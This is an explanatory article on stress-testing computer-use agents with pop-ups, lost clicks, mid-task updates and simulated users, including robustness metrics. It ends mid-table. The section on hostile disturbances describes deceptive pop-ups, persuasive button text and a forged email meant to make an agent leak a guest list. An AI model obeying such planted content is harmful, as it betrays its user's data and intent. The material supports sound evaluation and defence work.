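# Stress-testing computer-use agents with interface noise and multi-turn user dialogue

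## Computer-use agents and the conditions they are usually tested in

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in ordinary software by observing the screen or page and issuing clicks, keystrokes or touches. A user asks it in plain language to do something, such as change a browser setting or file an expense claim, and it works through the same windows and menus that a person would use. Since it needs no special connection to each program, it can in principle operate anything with a screen, including old office systems. Most of what researchers know about these agents' abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. The usual benchmark gives the agent a freshly prepared machine and a single instruction, and after that only the agent's own actions change anything on the machine. In an actual office, update notices cover the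 form being filled in, and the person who made the request changes their mind halfway through. Some newer tests deliberately introduce such events during the task and record how the agent responds.

### How an agent runs and how a benchmark scores it

The agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot, and a model that can read images reasons about what the screen shows and what remains to be done. The model then outputs an action, such as clicking a certain point or typing a line of text. Software carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or impossible. The recorded sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory. Some agents also receive the accessibility tree, a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen, made mainly for screen readers. Some may also write and run code.

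In many agents a single model does all of this. UiPath, an office-automation software company, instead splits the work between a planner, which decides what to do next, and a grounder, which matches that decision to the right element or position on the screen and returns its coordinates. Grounding can fail even when the plan is good. UiPath ran its agents on the same simple tasks at several screen resolutions. Its best agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as planner, solved 94.12% of them on a small 1024×768 display and 69.12% on a 4K display. The appearance of the screen alone can therefore change a score substantially.

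The agent in this loop also can't see what happens between screenshots, so it chooses each click from a slightly outdated image. If a dialog box opens between the screenshot and the click, the click lands on the dialog box, and the agent finds out only if it looks carefully at the next screenshot.

Most benchmarks use an automatic check of the machine's final state to determine whether a run succeeded. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, each with a configuration file that sets the machine's starting state and a script that inspects the machine afterwards. Testers may leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. WebArena does something similar for the web, with 812 tasks generated from 241 templates, and AndroidWorld has tasks in Android phone apps.

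A check on the final state accepts any route to the right result, but it reveals very little about the route. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge whether agents met each one. Claude Opus 5, which scores 83.4% on OSWorld, met 75.7% of the subgoals. The two figures count different things, so the gap between them does not measure how many failures a final check misses. But the subgoals show where a run went wrong, unlike a pass or fail at the end.

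The checks are also sometimes wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the checker had rejected an acceptable result, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. When an agent fails a run that has been disturbed, the cause may therefore be a scoring error or a broken task rather than the disturbance. Qian reviewed only failures, so the audit doesn't show how many passes were undeserved.

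Then there is the step budget. Each pass through the loop usually counts as one step, benchmarks cap the number of steps, and when the agent reaches the cap the checker scores whatever it has left behind. The size of the cap matters a good deal. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for the repaired edition of OSWorld, has scores for several models at three budgets:

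| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

All four improve when the limit rises to 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gain nothing beyond that, presumably because they were stuck rather than short of steps. In disturbed runs, closing a pop-up takes a step or two and repeating a lost click takes another, so an agent under a tight limit can handle the disturbance correctly and still run out of steps before finishing the task.

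### What a clean score measures

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. In July 2025 the benchmark's maintainers released a repaired edition, described in XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), and most scores since then refer to that edition. *OSWorld 2.0*, by XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on it by mid-2026. On August 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the official results that Yutori reproduces. The top entry there, at 90.2%, is Intelligence Indeed's agent, which wraps models in a structured workflow and may write code as well as click. Steel.dev's tracker *OSWorld* (2026), last updated on October 11, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, the highest score for a single model.

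All of these exceed the human figure, though that figure comes from the original tasks, before the repairs. Small differences between entries mean little, since the same model, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% in one official run and averaged 85.0% over five runs in Anthropic's own set-up. OpenAI's newest models can no longer be compared this way, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports results on OSWorld 2.0 but not OSWorld-Verified. This successor benchmark has far longer tasks, which include messages that arrive mid-run. When it launched, the best agent completed 20.6% of tasks. Steel.dev has since recorded 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading.

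Agents now do very well on the desktop tasks of OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's published list of repairs to the benchmark is a good guide to what those tasks contain. Users reported about 300 faults in the benchmark's first fifteen months. Some websites showed agents CAPTCHAs or blocked them outright. Others changed their layout, and one removed the export button that a task depended on. The office suite LibreOffice sometimes took a minute to open on a new virtual machine, so set-up commands could run before its window was ready. The team routed some traffic through proxies, replaced a heavily protected ticket site with a more accessible one, and made the set-up wait until each file had opened.

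The team also fixed ambiguous requests. "Resize image" could mean the image or one of its layers, and "fill all blank cells" did not specify a range. Where possible, the team widened the checker to accept every reasonable reading; otherwise, it rewrote the instruction to allow only one.

UiPath takes the same view of its own benchmark, which restores every application to an exact starting state. It says random pop-ups and background events are among the things that make debugging and scoring inconsistent. Controlling these conditions is surely right for measurement, because two laboratories' agents cannot be fairly compared if a website blocks one on Monday and admits the other on Tuesday. But the pop-ups, slow windows and vague requests that benchmark teams remove for fairness are also a large part of what agents face in real use. When UiPath analysed the failures of agents built on 2025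 models, it found that they often got stuck when the interface did something unexpected and lacked safe ways to explore other routes. Testing on a clean machine cannot show whether later models have overcome these problems.

The single instruction leaves out just as much. One typical OSWorld request reads, "Can you make my computer bring back the last tab I shut down?" Everything the agent needs is in the sentence or on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that a typical task of this kind takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, which leaves little time for a user to change their mind. The agent also has no one to ask. In one example from XLANG Lab, the request was to turn off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was already unavailable. A human assistant would report this and ask what the person wanted. The agent could only guess whether the checker was set to accept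 a success or a declaration that the task was impossible.

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) extends the complaint to WebArena and AndroidWorld, whose tasks it calls mostly static. They are static in the sense that the environment mostly doesn't change while the agent thinks. The applications do respond to the agent's actions, and it must deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

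### One task, disturbed in four ways

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book Room 4 for the budget meeting on Thursday at ten and invite the team. On a clean machine, the agent opens the calendar, fills in the form, saves it, sends the invitations and stops. The checker looks in the calendar for one booking with the right room, day, hour and guests.

A software-update notice might open over the form just as the agent is about to press Save. This is an example of interface noise, a benign disturbance, such as a pop-up or a lost click, that leaves the task and its success test unchanged. Deliberately adding such noise under controlled conditions is called noise injection. In this example, the agent has to recognize that its click never reached the form, close the notice, check that the text it typed is still there, and press Save again. Returning to the task and completing it in this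 way is called recovery. An agent is robust to noise, roughly speaking, if its success does not depend on whether the noise occurred.

Suppose instead that an email arrives from the facilities office saying that Room 4 is closed on Thursday and the meeting will be in Room 7. This is a task-relevant update, information that arrives during a run and changes the correct result. The original checker would now mark a Room 4 booking as correct, so the tester has to write another one. An agent that read the inbox at the start and never checked it again will book Room 4. It is relying on stale state, meaning a screen, fact or instruction that has changed since the agent saw it.

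The worker may also write to the agent directly, for example, "Sorry, make it Friday." A user interruption is an unprompted message that the user sends during a run to add to, correct or withdraw part of the request. The message is clearly meant for the agent, so the hard part is working out how much of the original request still applies. In this example, the day changes but the room, hour and guests stay the same, and if the Thursday booking already exists, the agent must cancel it. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes "treated steering messages as a new goal" and lost track of the original request or its constraints.

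Finally, the worker may belong to two teams, with nothing on the machine to indicate which one to invite to a budget meeting. The agent then has to ask, and the user's reply with the missing information is called a clarification. Nothing on the screen prompts the agent to ask, so it must notice for itself that information is missing. It must also judge whether the question is worth asking, since an assistant that asks about everything saves no time. To run such a test without a person on call, testers use a simulated user, a language model given limited knowledge and told to answer or instruct the agent as a user would. The checker also needs careful design, because an agent that guesses between two teams will invite the right one about half the time, so a correct invitation list is weak evidence that it asked. A request that comes after the work is finished, such as booking the same room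 for next month, is a follow-up turn, not an interruption.

Each of these events looks easy to handle alone, but the agent must ignore some and act on others, and they can look much alike. The update notice and the alert for the facilities email may both appear as a small box in the corner of the screen. An agent that closes every such box will do well in a test made up of pop-ups, but it will miss the email and book a closed room. An agent that opens every box will find the email, but it will also start installing software and use up steps on newsletters. Either agent could pass a test that contained only the kind of event that suits its habit, without judging which events matter. The agent also can't sort events by their form, because relevance depends on the task. The email about Room 4's closure matters to an agent booking that room but is noise to one renaming files on the same computer.

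### Benign and hostile disturbances

Unlike the update notice, which only gets in the way, hostile content is designed to mislead an agent. Someone plants text or images where the agent will see them, to make it do something its user never asked for. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) showed that deceptive pop-ups that people would usually recognise and ignore could easily draw agents away from their tasks.

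Benign and hostile pop-ups call for different tests, even when they are identical in size and position. Tests with benign noise show how an agent handles the nuisances of ordinary use, and task completion is the natural measure. An attacker looks for whatever works best against a particular agent and tries again after a failure, so good average performance on typical pop-ups gives little assurance that the agent will withstand an attack. Tests with hostile pop-ups also need to check what the agent did besides completing the task. For example, a checker that reads only the calendar would pass an agent that booked Room 7 correctly but sent the guest list to a stranger along the way.

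The facilities email raises both problems at once. An agent that ignored everything in the inbox would be safe from forged emails but would miss genuine room changes. To do the job properly, an agent has to treat the news about Room 7 as information relevant to its user's existing request, and still refuse an email that tells it to forward the guest list. A good score on tests with pop-ups and lost clicks does not show that an agent can make this distinction.

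## How a disturbance is designed, injected and timed

The easiest way to test how an agent handles a disturbance is to show it a screenshot containing the disturbance and ask for its next action. The tester doesn't have to run a machine, every agent sees the same screenshot, and the tester can mark the answer by checking where the click would land. Early tests worked this way. Most newer tests disturb a running machine, which takes more work because the tester has to choose how and when to introduce the disturbance without breaking the task.

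### Tests on still screenshots

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, built 1,198 such pictures. Each comes with a user's goal and a list of available actions, with labels for those that serve the goal and those that follow the distraction. In 662 of them, a pop-up covers the homepage of a web shop, and the right action is to dismiss it. GPT-4 wrote the goal and the pop-up's text. A program then put the text into one of three box layouts, inserted the box into the page and took a screenshot. Another 250 pictures show a fake search result among real ones from Google, and 176 show an invented product among real recommendations. The last 110 show a Discord chat whose messages explain how to do something other than what the user wants.

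An answer could be correct, distracted or invalid, meaning that it matched nothing the agent could do on that screen. Ma and colleagues tested ten models, and these are the averages over the four scenarios for four of them:

| Model | Correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.31% | 9.09% | 20.19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.00% | 14.28% | 17.04% |
| GLM-4v | 36.69% | 28.36% | 35.15% |
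| SeeClick | 31.84% | 6.84% | 47.46% |

The rows don't add up to 100%, since one answer can match two labels and some available actions have neither label. SeeClick, a small model trained to find things on screens, had the lowest distraction rate of the ten models. Ma and colleagues count this in its favour, but nearly half its answers were invalid, and an answer that matches no available action can't count as distracted.

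The models were also given a written list of the available actions, to test whether distraction was just a problem of reading the screen. On the pop-up pictures, the list cut GPT-4o's invalid answers from 6.83% to 0.94%, but it did not help the model choose between the options, and distracted answers rose from 6.53% to 26.01%. These models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

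*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used disturbances that had really happened. The researchers recorded volunteers' routine use of 392 websites and desktop programs and turned the recordings into 5,318 tasks, each a series of screenshots paired with the correct actions. Only 200 of the tasks contain an anomaly. The anomalies are of seven types: a click that has no effect, a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a page that is slow to load and a lost network connection.

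UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open model trained to operate interfaces, completed 4.73% of these abnormal tasks, compared with 21.61% of normal tasks. CogAgent, a similar model, completed 2.14% and 14.38%, respectively. Three general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, completed at most 1.32% of the normal tasks and none of the abnormal ones, so their scores had little room to fall. They often chose the right action but rarely clicked in the right place.

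UI-TARS and CogAgent score much lower on the abnormal tasks than on the normal ones, but the two sets contain different tasks rather than the same tasks with and without a disturbance, so the abnormal ones may simply be harder. The scoring is also very strict, since every action and click position has to match one recorded route. In that route, the agent reports an advertisement to a human before closing it, so an agent that just closed the advertisement and carried on, as most users would want, would fail.

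A more basic problem is that neither test can show whether an agent recovers from a mistake. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who test agents on Android phones in *D-GARA*, point out that a recorded test shows the agent the correct next screenshot even after a mistake. If the agent clicks on an advertisement, the next screenshot still shows the task continuing as the volunteer did it, so the agent never has to find its way back from the advertiser's page. In one GUI-Robust task, a login page appeared on 58.com and UI-TARS tried to click on "58.com" again. Yang and colleagues say this would cause an endless loop of redirects. They are probably right, but they inferred the loop, because the test had no live site. Recorded tests can also underrate an agent, because one that would have corrected a bad click a step later still fails the task. Yang and colleagues name the static design as a limitation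 and plan a version in which agents interact with simulated environments.

### What a disturbance acts on

On a running machine, a disturbance can change what the agent sees, what its actions lead to, or the condition of the machine itself. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, build a definition of robustness on this. Their benchmark applies nine kinds of disturbance, which they call corruptions, to every OSWorld task, giving 3,321 disturbed tasks. An agent's ordinary score on a clean machine is its expected reward:

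> E [ R(s_T = y | x, (S, O, A, 𝒯)) ], over all tasks (x, y) in D

Here x is the instruction, y is the result it asks for, and D is the set of tasks. S is the set of states the machine can be in, including its files, settings and open windows. O is the observation function, which turns a state into what the agent receives, in this case a screenshot. A is the set of actions the agent can take, and 𝒯 gives the state that follows when it takes one of them. The run ends after at most T steps in the state s_T, and the reward R is a number between 0 and 1 for how well that state meets the objective y. E stands for the expected value, in practice the average. Robustness to corruption is then:

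> E [ R(s_T = y | x, (Cᵢ(S), Cᵢ(O), A, Cᵢ(𝒯))) ], over all tasks (x, y) in D and all corruptions Cᵢ in C

C is the set of corruptions, and Cᵢ is one of them. A corruption leaves the instruction, objective and reward unchanged, so it counts as interface noise and not a task-relevant update. The action set A is also unchanged, since the agent can still click and type freely.

A caption drawn across the bottom of the screenshot, as a music player might show, corrupts the observation, because it changes the picture but not the machine. An accidental touch corrupts the transition. At step 3, the tester's software clicks a random button, which leaves the machine in a state that the agent's own last action would not have produced. Cutting off the internet before the run begins corrupts the state. These categories can overlap. Sun and colleagues class the launch of an unrelated program as a visual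 disturbance, but it opens a real window, so it changes the machine's state as well as the picture.

Robustness defined this way is an absolute success rate, so an agent that performs poorly on a clean machine will also score poorly on robustness, even if the disturbances don't affect it. The score also depends on which corruptions the tester includes. AgentHijack weights them equally, so a locked screen counts as much as a pop-up, although most people see far more pop-ups in a working day. The averages Sun and colleagues publish also include the clean run, which their definition excludes, and this raises the figures slightly.

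### Where the disturbance gets in

Testers can create identical-looking pop-ups in several ways, and the method determines how the agent can respond.

The simplest method is to alter the screenshot before the agent sees it. AgentHijack draws pop-ups, captions and stray marks onto the picture, and shrinks it to simulate a change of resolution. This is easy to control, but a drawn pop-up has no window behind it. If the agent clicks its OK button, the click goes to whatever the real screen has at that spot. The agent also seems unable to close the pop-up. AgentHijack's settings include a step number for accidental touches but not for pop-ups, so the pop-up apparently returns in every screenshot. If so, the best response is to ignore it and click through it, which would fail on a real machine whenever the pop-up covered the target. This kind of test can show whether clutter spoils an agent's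 aim, but not whether the agent would close the update notice over the booking form and press Save again.

The wording of these pop-ups also differs from that of an update notice. Sun and colleagues took the drawing method from Zhang, Yu and Yang's work on hostile pop-ups, and their default text tells the agent to install a new extension and click to continue. In a small trial with eight goals, Ma and colleagues rewrote the accept button so that it seemed to fit the user's real goal, and GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5.00% to 39.47%. Testers who want to measure the effect of ordinary nuisances therefore need to avoid persuasive text.

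Commands that run inside the virtual machine produce real effects. A command can open a dialog box that takes the keyboard focus, and the agent can close it like any other window. AgentHijack uses a keyboard shortcut to minimise every open program, and firewall rules to cut off the internet. The firewall must still allow the connection between the virtual machine and its host computer, because the agent's screenshots and clicks travel over it.

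For web tasks, *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) serves saved copies of websites from a local machine and uses a script to edit the DOM, the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. The script can, for example, add a fake search bar or shrink the button that closes a box. The added elements are part of the page, so they can respond to clicks. Because the test uses saved copies, redesigns of the original sites don't affect it. The method can only change what is inside the page, so it can't produce a system update notice.

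RealGUINoise's phone tests inject disturbances by changing the source code of Android apps. The tester installs either the clean or the disturbed build. The disturbance can be anything a programmer could write into an app, but the method works only for apps whose source code the tester has.

D-GARA includes commercial apps such as Amazon and Weibo, whose code outsiders can't edit, so Chen and colleagues wrote a separate app that displays dialogs over them. This app has a few general layouts, and a configuration file supplies the text, such as a low-battery warning or a request for permission to use the phone's location. The dialogs look the same on every phone, whereas Android's own differ between devices and versions. Because an imitation permission dialog controls nothing, D-GARA runs commands that give the agent's answer consequences, which a recorded test can't do. If the agent accepts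 the location request, D-GARA opens the settings screen where a user would grant the permission, and if the agent refuses, it closes the app.

The tester can also alter the software that carries out the agent's actions. If the software drops a click, the next screenshot shows an unchanged screen, and an agent that assumes the click worked will act as if the screen had changed. GUI-Robust includes a static version of this test, in which the agent is shown a screen where the last click had no effect and should report the failure and try again. Carrying out an action twice is a harsher test, but it is harder to keep fair because the agent can't always undo the result. A second click on a checkbox undoes the first, and a second click on Save could book Room 4 twice, which the agent can correct if it checks. But if the repeated click sends the invitations, the team gets two copies and the agent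 can't recall them.

### The design of OSWorld-Noisy

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, a paper mainly about training, describe their noise in unusual detail. Their benchmark, OSWorld-Noisy, keeps OSWorld's tasks and checkers and adds an imaginary second user who does small things on the same desktop while the agent works. A library of 153 generators produces this activity. Each generator returns a command for the machine to run, and since it picks some details at random, it can produce many different events. The library has three parts:

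| Kind of noise | Generators | Examples | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone at work in another program | 45 | Writing a note, browsing folders, typing in a terminal | Bring its own window back to the front |
| Background interruptions | 99 | Notifications, update and backup dialogs, browser prompts | Dismiss, ignore or wait |
| Interference with the task's window | 9 | Pushing, shrinking or partly covering it | Move or resize the window, or wait |

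Three rules keep the noise from ruining the task. A noise command may send keystrokes and clicks only to windows it has opened and brought to the front. It may not touch any file or folder that the checker refers to. The agent must be able to recover with a few ordinary actions. AgentHijack's accidental touch would break the first rule, because a random click in the task's own program might change the user's work. Even under these rules, the agent's own typing can go to the wrong window. If a note-taking window comes to the front while the agent is filling in a form, the text ends up in the note, and the agent has to notice and type it again.

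Zhou and colleagues reserve 24 generators for evaluation and use the other 129 for training, so an agent that has learned to close particular dialogs in training will face different ones in the test. However, 86 of the 300 evaluation tasks are also training tasks. Zhou and colleagues started with 368 tasks and removed 13 whose checkers gave unstable results after a quick reset and 55 that needed a proxy to reach a website. Most of the removed tasks were web tasks, and the number of Chrome tasks fell from 46 to 16, so OSWorld-Noisy mostly tests agents on desktop programs.

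A schedule specifies which command to run in each attempt and at which step. In training, the amount of noise depends on how often the agent already succeeds at the task. Below a 10% success rate there is none, from 10% to 25% there is one event, from 25% to 50% there are one to three, and above 50% there are three to five. This is meant to keep noise from overwhelming the agent on tasks it can barely do. In evaluation, every task gets exactly one event. Zhou and colleagues prepare the evaluation schedules in advance and use the same ones for every model, so no model gains an advantage from getting easier interruptions by chance.

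They publish no sample schedule, so the example below is invented but follows their rules. The task is to make Bing the browser's default search engine. The schedule's only entry runs a command at step 4 to open a small backup reminder over the browser.

| Step | Clean run | Disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the browser menu | Opens the browser menu |
| 2 | Opens Settings | Opens Settings |
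| 3 | Opens the search engine page | Opens the search engine page |
| 4 | Clicks Change | Sees the reminder and presses Esc |
| 5 | Selects Bing | Clicks Change |
| 6 | Confirms | Selects Bing |
| 7 | Declares the task finished | Confirms |
| 8 | | Declares the task finished |

The command opens its own window, sends nothing to the browser and doesn't change the browser settings that the checker reads. One key press closes the reminder. The first steps are free of noise because Zhou and colleagues protect the setup phase. An agent with their limit of 15 steps has plenty left after step 4 to recover. The checker runs at the end as it would after a run without noise. If the agent had clicked a button on the reminder, opened a backup program and stayed in it until step 15, the checker would have found the old search engine and recorded a failure.

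With one event per task, it is hard to compare precisely how much each disturbance harms performance, because each of the 24 generators is used on only about a dozen tasks on average, and those tasks differ in difficulty. Testing every task with several disturbances, as AgentHijack does, makes the comparison much easier but multiplies the number of runs.

### When the disturbance fires

The simplest timing rule is a fixed step number. AgentHijack sends its accidental touch and minimises the windows at step 3 by default, and in one experiment Sun and colleagues compared steps 3, 6 and 12 of a maximum of 15. OSWorld-Noisy also uses fixed steps, which are easy to reproduce. But agents can be at different points in the task at the same step. In the Bing task, one agent might still be looking for the settings menu at step 4, while another has typed the address of the settings page directly and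 is about to confirm. The reminder interrupts both, but the second has much less to remember and redo. An agent that finishes in nine steps also never meets a disturbance set for step 12, so late disturbances only affect slow runs, which are more likely to be going badly already.

Timing a disturbance by relative progress partly accounts for differences in agents' speed. The tester first records how many steps an agent needs on a clean machine, then injects the disturbance at, say, half that number, so that fast and slow agents both encounter it about midway. This requires a clean run for every agent and task, preferably several, because the same agent can take six steps one time and eleven the next. Half the steps may also not be half the work, since an agent can spend five steps finding a menu and then do everything that matters in two.

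D-GARA triggers disturbances based on what is on the screen. After each action, it reads the phone's layout file, which lists the text and buttons on display, and checks it against a set of rules. One rule for a navigation app has the keywords "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" with a threshold of 0.75, so a location request appears when at least three of the four are present. Every agent that reaches this screen is interrupted at the same point in the task, however many steps it took. An agent that reaches its destination by another route isn't interrupted, and a loose set of keywords can match the wrong screen. The rule also favours weak agents, because those that never reach the screen avoid the disturbance.

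Two tests with the same dialog on the same screen can differ in difficulty solely because of the order of events within a step. When a D-GARA rule fires, the software takes a new screenshot that includes the dialog and gives it to the agent, so the agent always sees the dialog before it acts. To reproduce the update notice that opens just as the agent presses Save, the tester has to open it after taking the screenshot but before carrying out the click, so that the agent gets no warning.

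### Checking that the task is solvable and the disturbance arrives

A failed run counts against the agent only if success was still possible. OSWorld-Noisy relies on its rules to ensure this, which is reasonable as long as every generator obeys them. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that their disturbances worked reliably and left the original functions intact. Human annotators then carried out a sample of the disturbed tasks, covering every category of noise, and completed all of them within the ten steps that agents are allowed. This is good evidence that the sampled tasks were still possible, both with the disturbance and within the step limit. To check every task, a tester could replay a successful clean run of each one with the disturbance switched on, add the actions that clear it, and see whether the checker still passes the result.

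Some of AgentHijack's tasks would probably fail such a check. Its network corruption blocks outside traffic from before the first step, so a task that needs a website can't proceed until someone lifts the block. Another corruption locks the screen before the agent starts. Sun and colleagues include the machine's password in their prompt for general-purpose models but not in their prompt for the UI-TARS models, which therefore can't unlock the screen. When an agent can't get past an obstacle, the best it can do is stop and report it. In GUI-Robust, reporting to a human is the correct answer to a login page or a CAPTCHA. AgentHijack keeps OSWorld's original checkers, which for most tasks can't reward a sensible report.

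The opposite problem is that the agent may never encounter the disturbance. It may finish before the scheduled step, a dialog may open behind the window it is using, or a notification may vanish while the model is still generating its next action. These runs still count as disturbed, so the agent looks more robust than it is. Suppose a dialog cuts the success rate from 80% to 60% in runs where the agent encounters it. If that happens in only half the runs, the measured success rate falls by only 10 points.

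Zhou and colleagues report no check of this kind for OSWorld-Noisy. Running the schedule as written ensures that the same commands run at the same steps for every model, but not that their effects were on the screen when the agent's observation was captured. D-GARA has better evidence because its software takes a new screenshot after each dialog appears, which records what the agent was shown. Any tester can keep a similar record by logging when the command ran and checking for the new window in the next screenshot.

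Discarding the runs that ended before the disturbance would create a new bias, because the remaining runs are longer, and long runs fail more often even without a disturbance. It is fairer to compare the remaining runs with clean runs that were also still going at the step where the disturbance occurred.

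## How clean and disturbed runs are compared

An agent that fails a task in a disturbed run might have failed it anyway. Testers therefore use paired runs, in which the agent does the same task with and without the disturbance. The model, instruction, step limit and checker stay the same, so a difference in results can't come from a harder task.

A difference between a clean run and a disturbed run can come from luck, because agents rarely do the same thing twice. Suppose an agent books a room on a clean machine but fails when an update notice appears. The notice may have caused the failure, or the agent may succeed only six times in ten even on a clean machine. Testers therefore need several runs in each condition and a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can make the disturbance appear several times more or less harmful.

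### Measuring success over several runs

The simplest measure is the single-run success rate, the number of successful runs divided by the number of all runs. If it is p_c in clean runs and p_n in disturbed ones, then:

> relative degradation = (p_c − p_n) / p_c

An agent whose score falls from 60% to 40% and one whose score falls from 30% to 10% both lose 20 points, but the relative degradation is one third for the first and two thirds for the second. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of web agents, instead reports the share of clean performance that an agent retains, which is one minus the relative degradation. Both measures become erratic when the clean score is low, because one or two tasks can then change the ratio a great deal.

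Many papers report pass@k instead, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. For a task with n runs, of which c succeeded, the usual estimate is:

> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k runs chosen at random are all failures. With three runs and k = 3, a task scores 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score is the average of its task scores. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a task's expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

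Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, use a stricter measure, pass^k, which estimates the probability that all k attempts succeed:

> pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For independent runs its expected value is p^k. The three measures give very different pictures of the same damage. Suppose a disturbance lowers an agent's chance of success on every task from 0.6 to 0.4:

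| Measure | Clean | Disturbed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run success | 0.600 | 0.400 | 33% |
| pass@3 | 0.936 | 0.784 | 16% |
| pass^3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 70% |

Pass@3 halves the apparent loss because an agent that fails once usually succeeds on one of its other two attempts. A user who asks for a meeting room gets one attempt, so the first row is closest to what that user would experience.

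How much pass@3 understates the damage also depends on how good the agent is. If the chance of success falls from 0.06 to 0.04, again by a third, pass@3 falls by 32%. A strong agent can therefore look twice as robust as a weak one when both have lost the same share of their successes.

When tasks differ in difficulty, pass@3 can exaggerate a loss. For example, suppose an agent always solves one task and solves a second task 20% of the time. If a disturbance makes the second task impossible, average single-run success falls from 0.6 to 0.5, or 17%, while pass@3 falls from 0.744 to 0.5, or 33%. Readers can't calculate the single-run loss from pass@3 without the results for each task.

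### Task completion in RealGUINoise

RealGUINoise uses pass@3 as its main measure. It has 42 types of noise and 207 tasks, of which 172 are on saved copies of websites and 35 are in five open-source Android apps. Wu and colleagues tested seven agent frameworks, meaning the software around a model that prepares its input and carries out its actions. Claude Computer Use, Browser-Use, OpenManus, Self-Operating Computer and WebVoyager worked on the web, and Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent worked on phones. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the other six on GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times clean and three times disturbed, with at most ten steps per run. A single step may contain several clicks, so the limit is looser for some agents than for others.

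GPT-5.5, rather than a script, checks the results by reading the whole trajectory and comparing it with a reference answer that the researchers wrote for the task. It is instructed to give credit for the correct action even if an error page follows, because a saved copy of a shop can't complete an order. It is also instructed to give credit if the agent took that action at any point and got confused later. This is reasonable for broken copies of websites, but it is generous to agents that get confused after a disturbance.

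Four members of the research team labelled a sample of trajectories to check the judge. It agreed with them on 94.44% of success verdicts and 97.22% of safety verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.88 for success and 0.84 for safety. The percentages match 34 and 35 out of 36 trajectories, so the sample was probably small, though a multiple of 36 could give the same percentages. The judge's input also includes the type of noise in each run. The agreement figures don't separate clean runs from disturbed ones, so they don't show whether this information affected the verdicts.

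Every agent did worse with noise. On the web, OpenManus had the smallest relative loss, at 13.8%. Self-Operating Computer scored highest in both conditions, but fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 16.6%. WebVoyager had the largest relative loss, at 42.9%, falling from 31.3% to 17.9%. Browser-Use and Claude Computer Use had losses between those of OpenManus and WebVoyager. On phones, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent both scored 40.0% on clean runs. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E scored 25.7%, a relative loss of 35.8%, and AppAgent scored 8.6%, a relative loss of 78.6%.

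Wu and colleagues chose pass@3 to allow for chance failures, but single-run losses may well be larger than the pass@3 losses. If all web tasks were equally hard for Self-Operating Computer, its 16.6% pass@3 loss would mean a fall of about 28% in single-run success. The web percentages don't match whole numbers of tasks out of 172, perhaps because Wu and colleagues ran each agent only on tasks compatible with it. If so, the agents faced somewhat different tasks, and ranking them is riskier than comparing each with its own clean runs.

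The phone percentages do fit 35 tasks. Both agents solved 14 of them clean, and with noise Mobile-Agent-E solved 9 and AppAgent 3. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use on paired results, is a good way to judge such small numbers. It ignores the tasks whose outcome stayed the same. If g tasks were gained and l were lost, the test statistic is:

> χ² = (g − l)² / (g + l)

An exact version of the test is safer with a handful of tasks. If noise made no difference, each task that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. Mobile-Agent-E had a net loss of five tasks. Even in the clearest case, five losses and no gains, chance would produce a split that lopsided in one direction or the other one time in 16, or about 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold. AppAgent's net loss of 11 tasks meets the threshold however the individual tasks changed, because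 chance would produce a split that lopsided at most 1.3% of the time. The phone results are therefore good evidence that noise harmed AppAgent but only suggestive evidence that it harmed Mobile-Agent-E.

### Which kinds of noise cost most

Wu and colleagues sort their noise by what it interferes with, and combine the agents' results for each category:

| Category | What it affects | Relative degradation in pass@3 |
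|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information or controls become available, as when a call interrupts the app | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the content means, as with misleading or contradictory labels | 26.7% |
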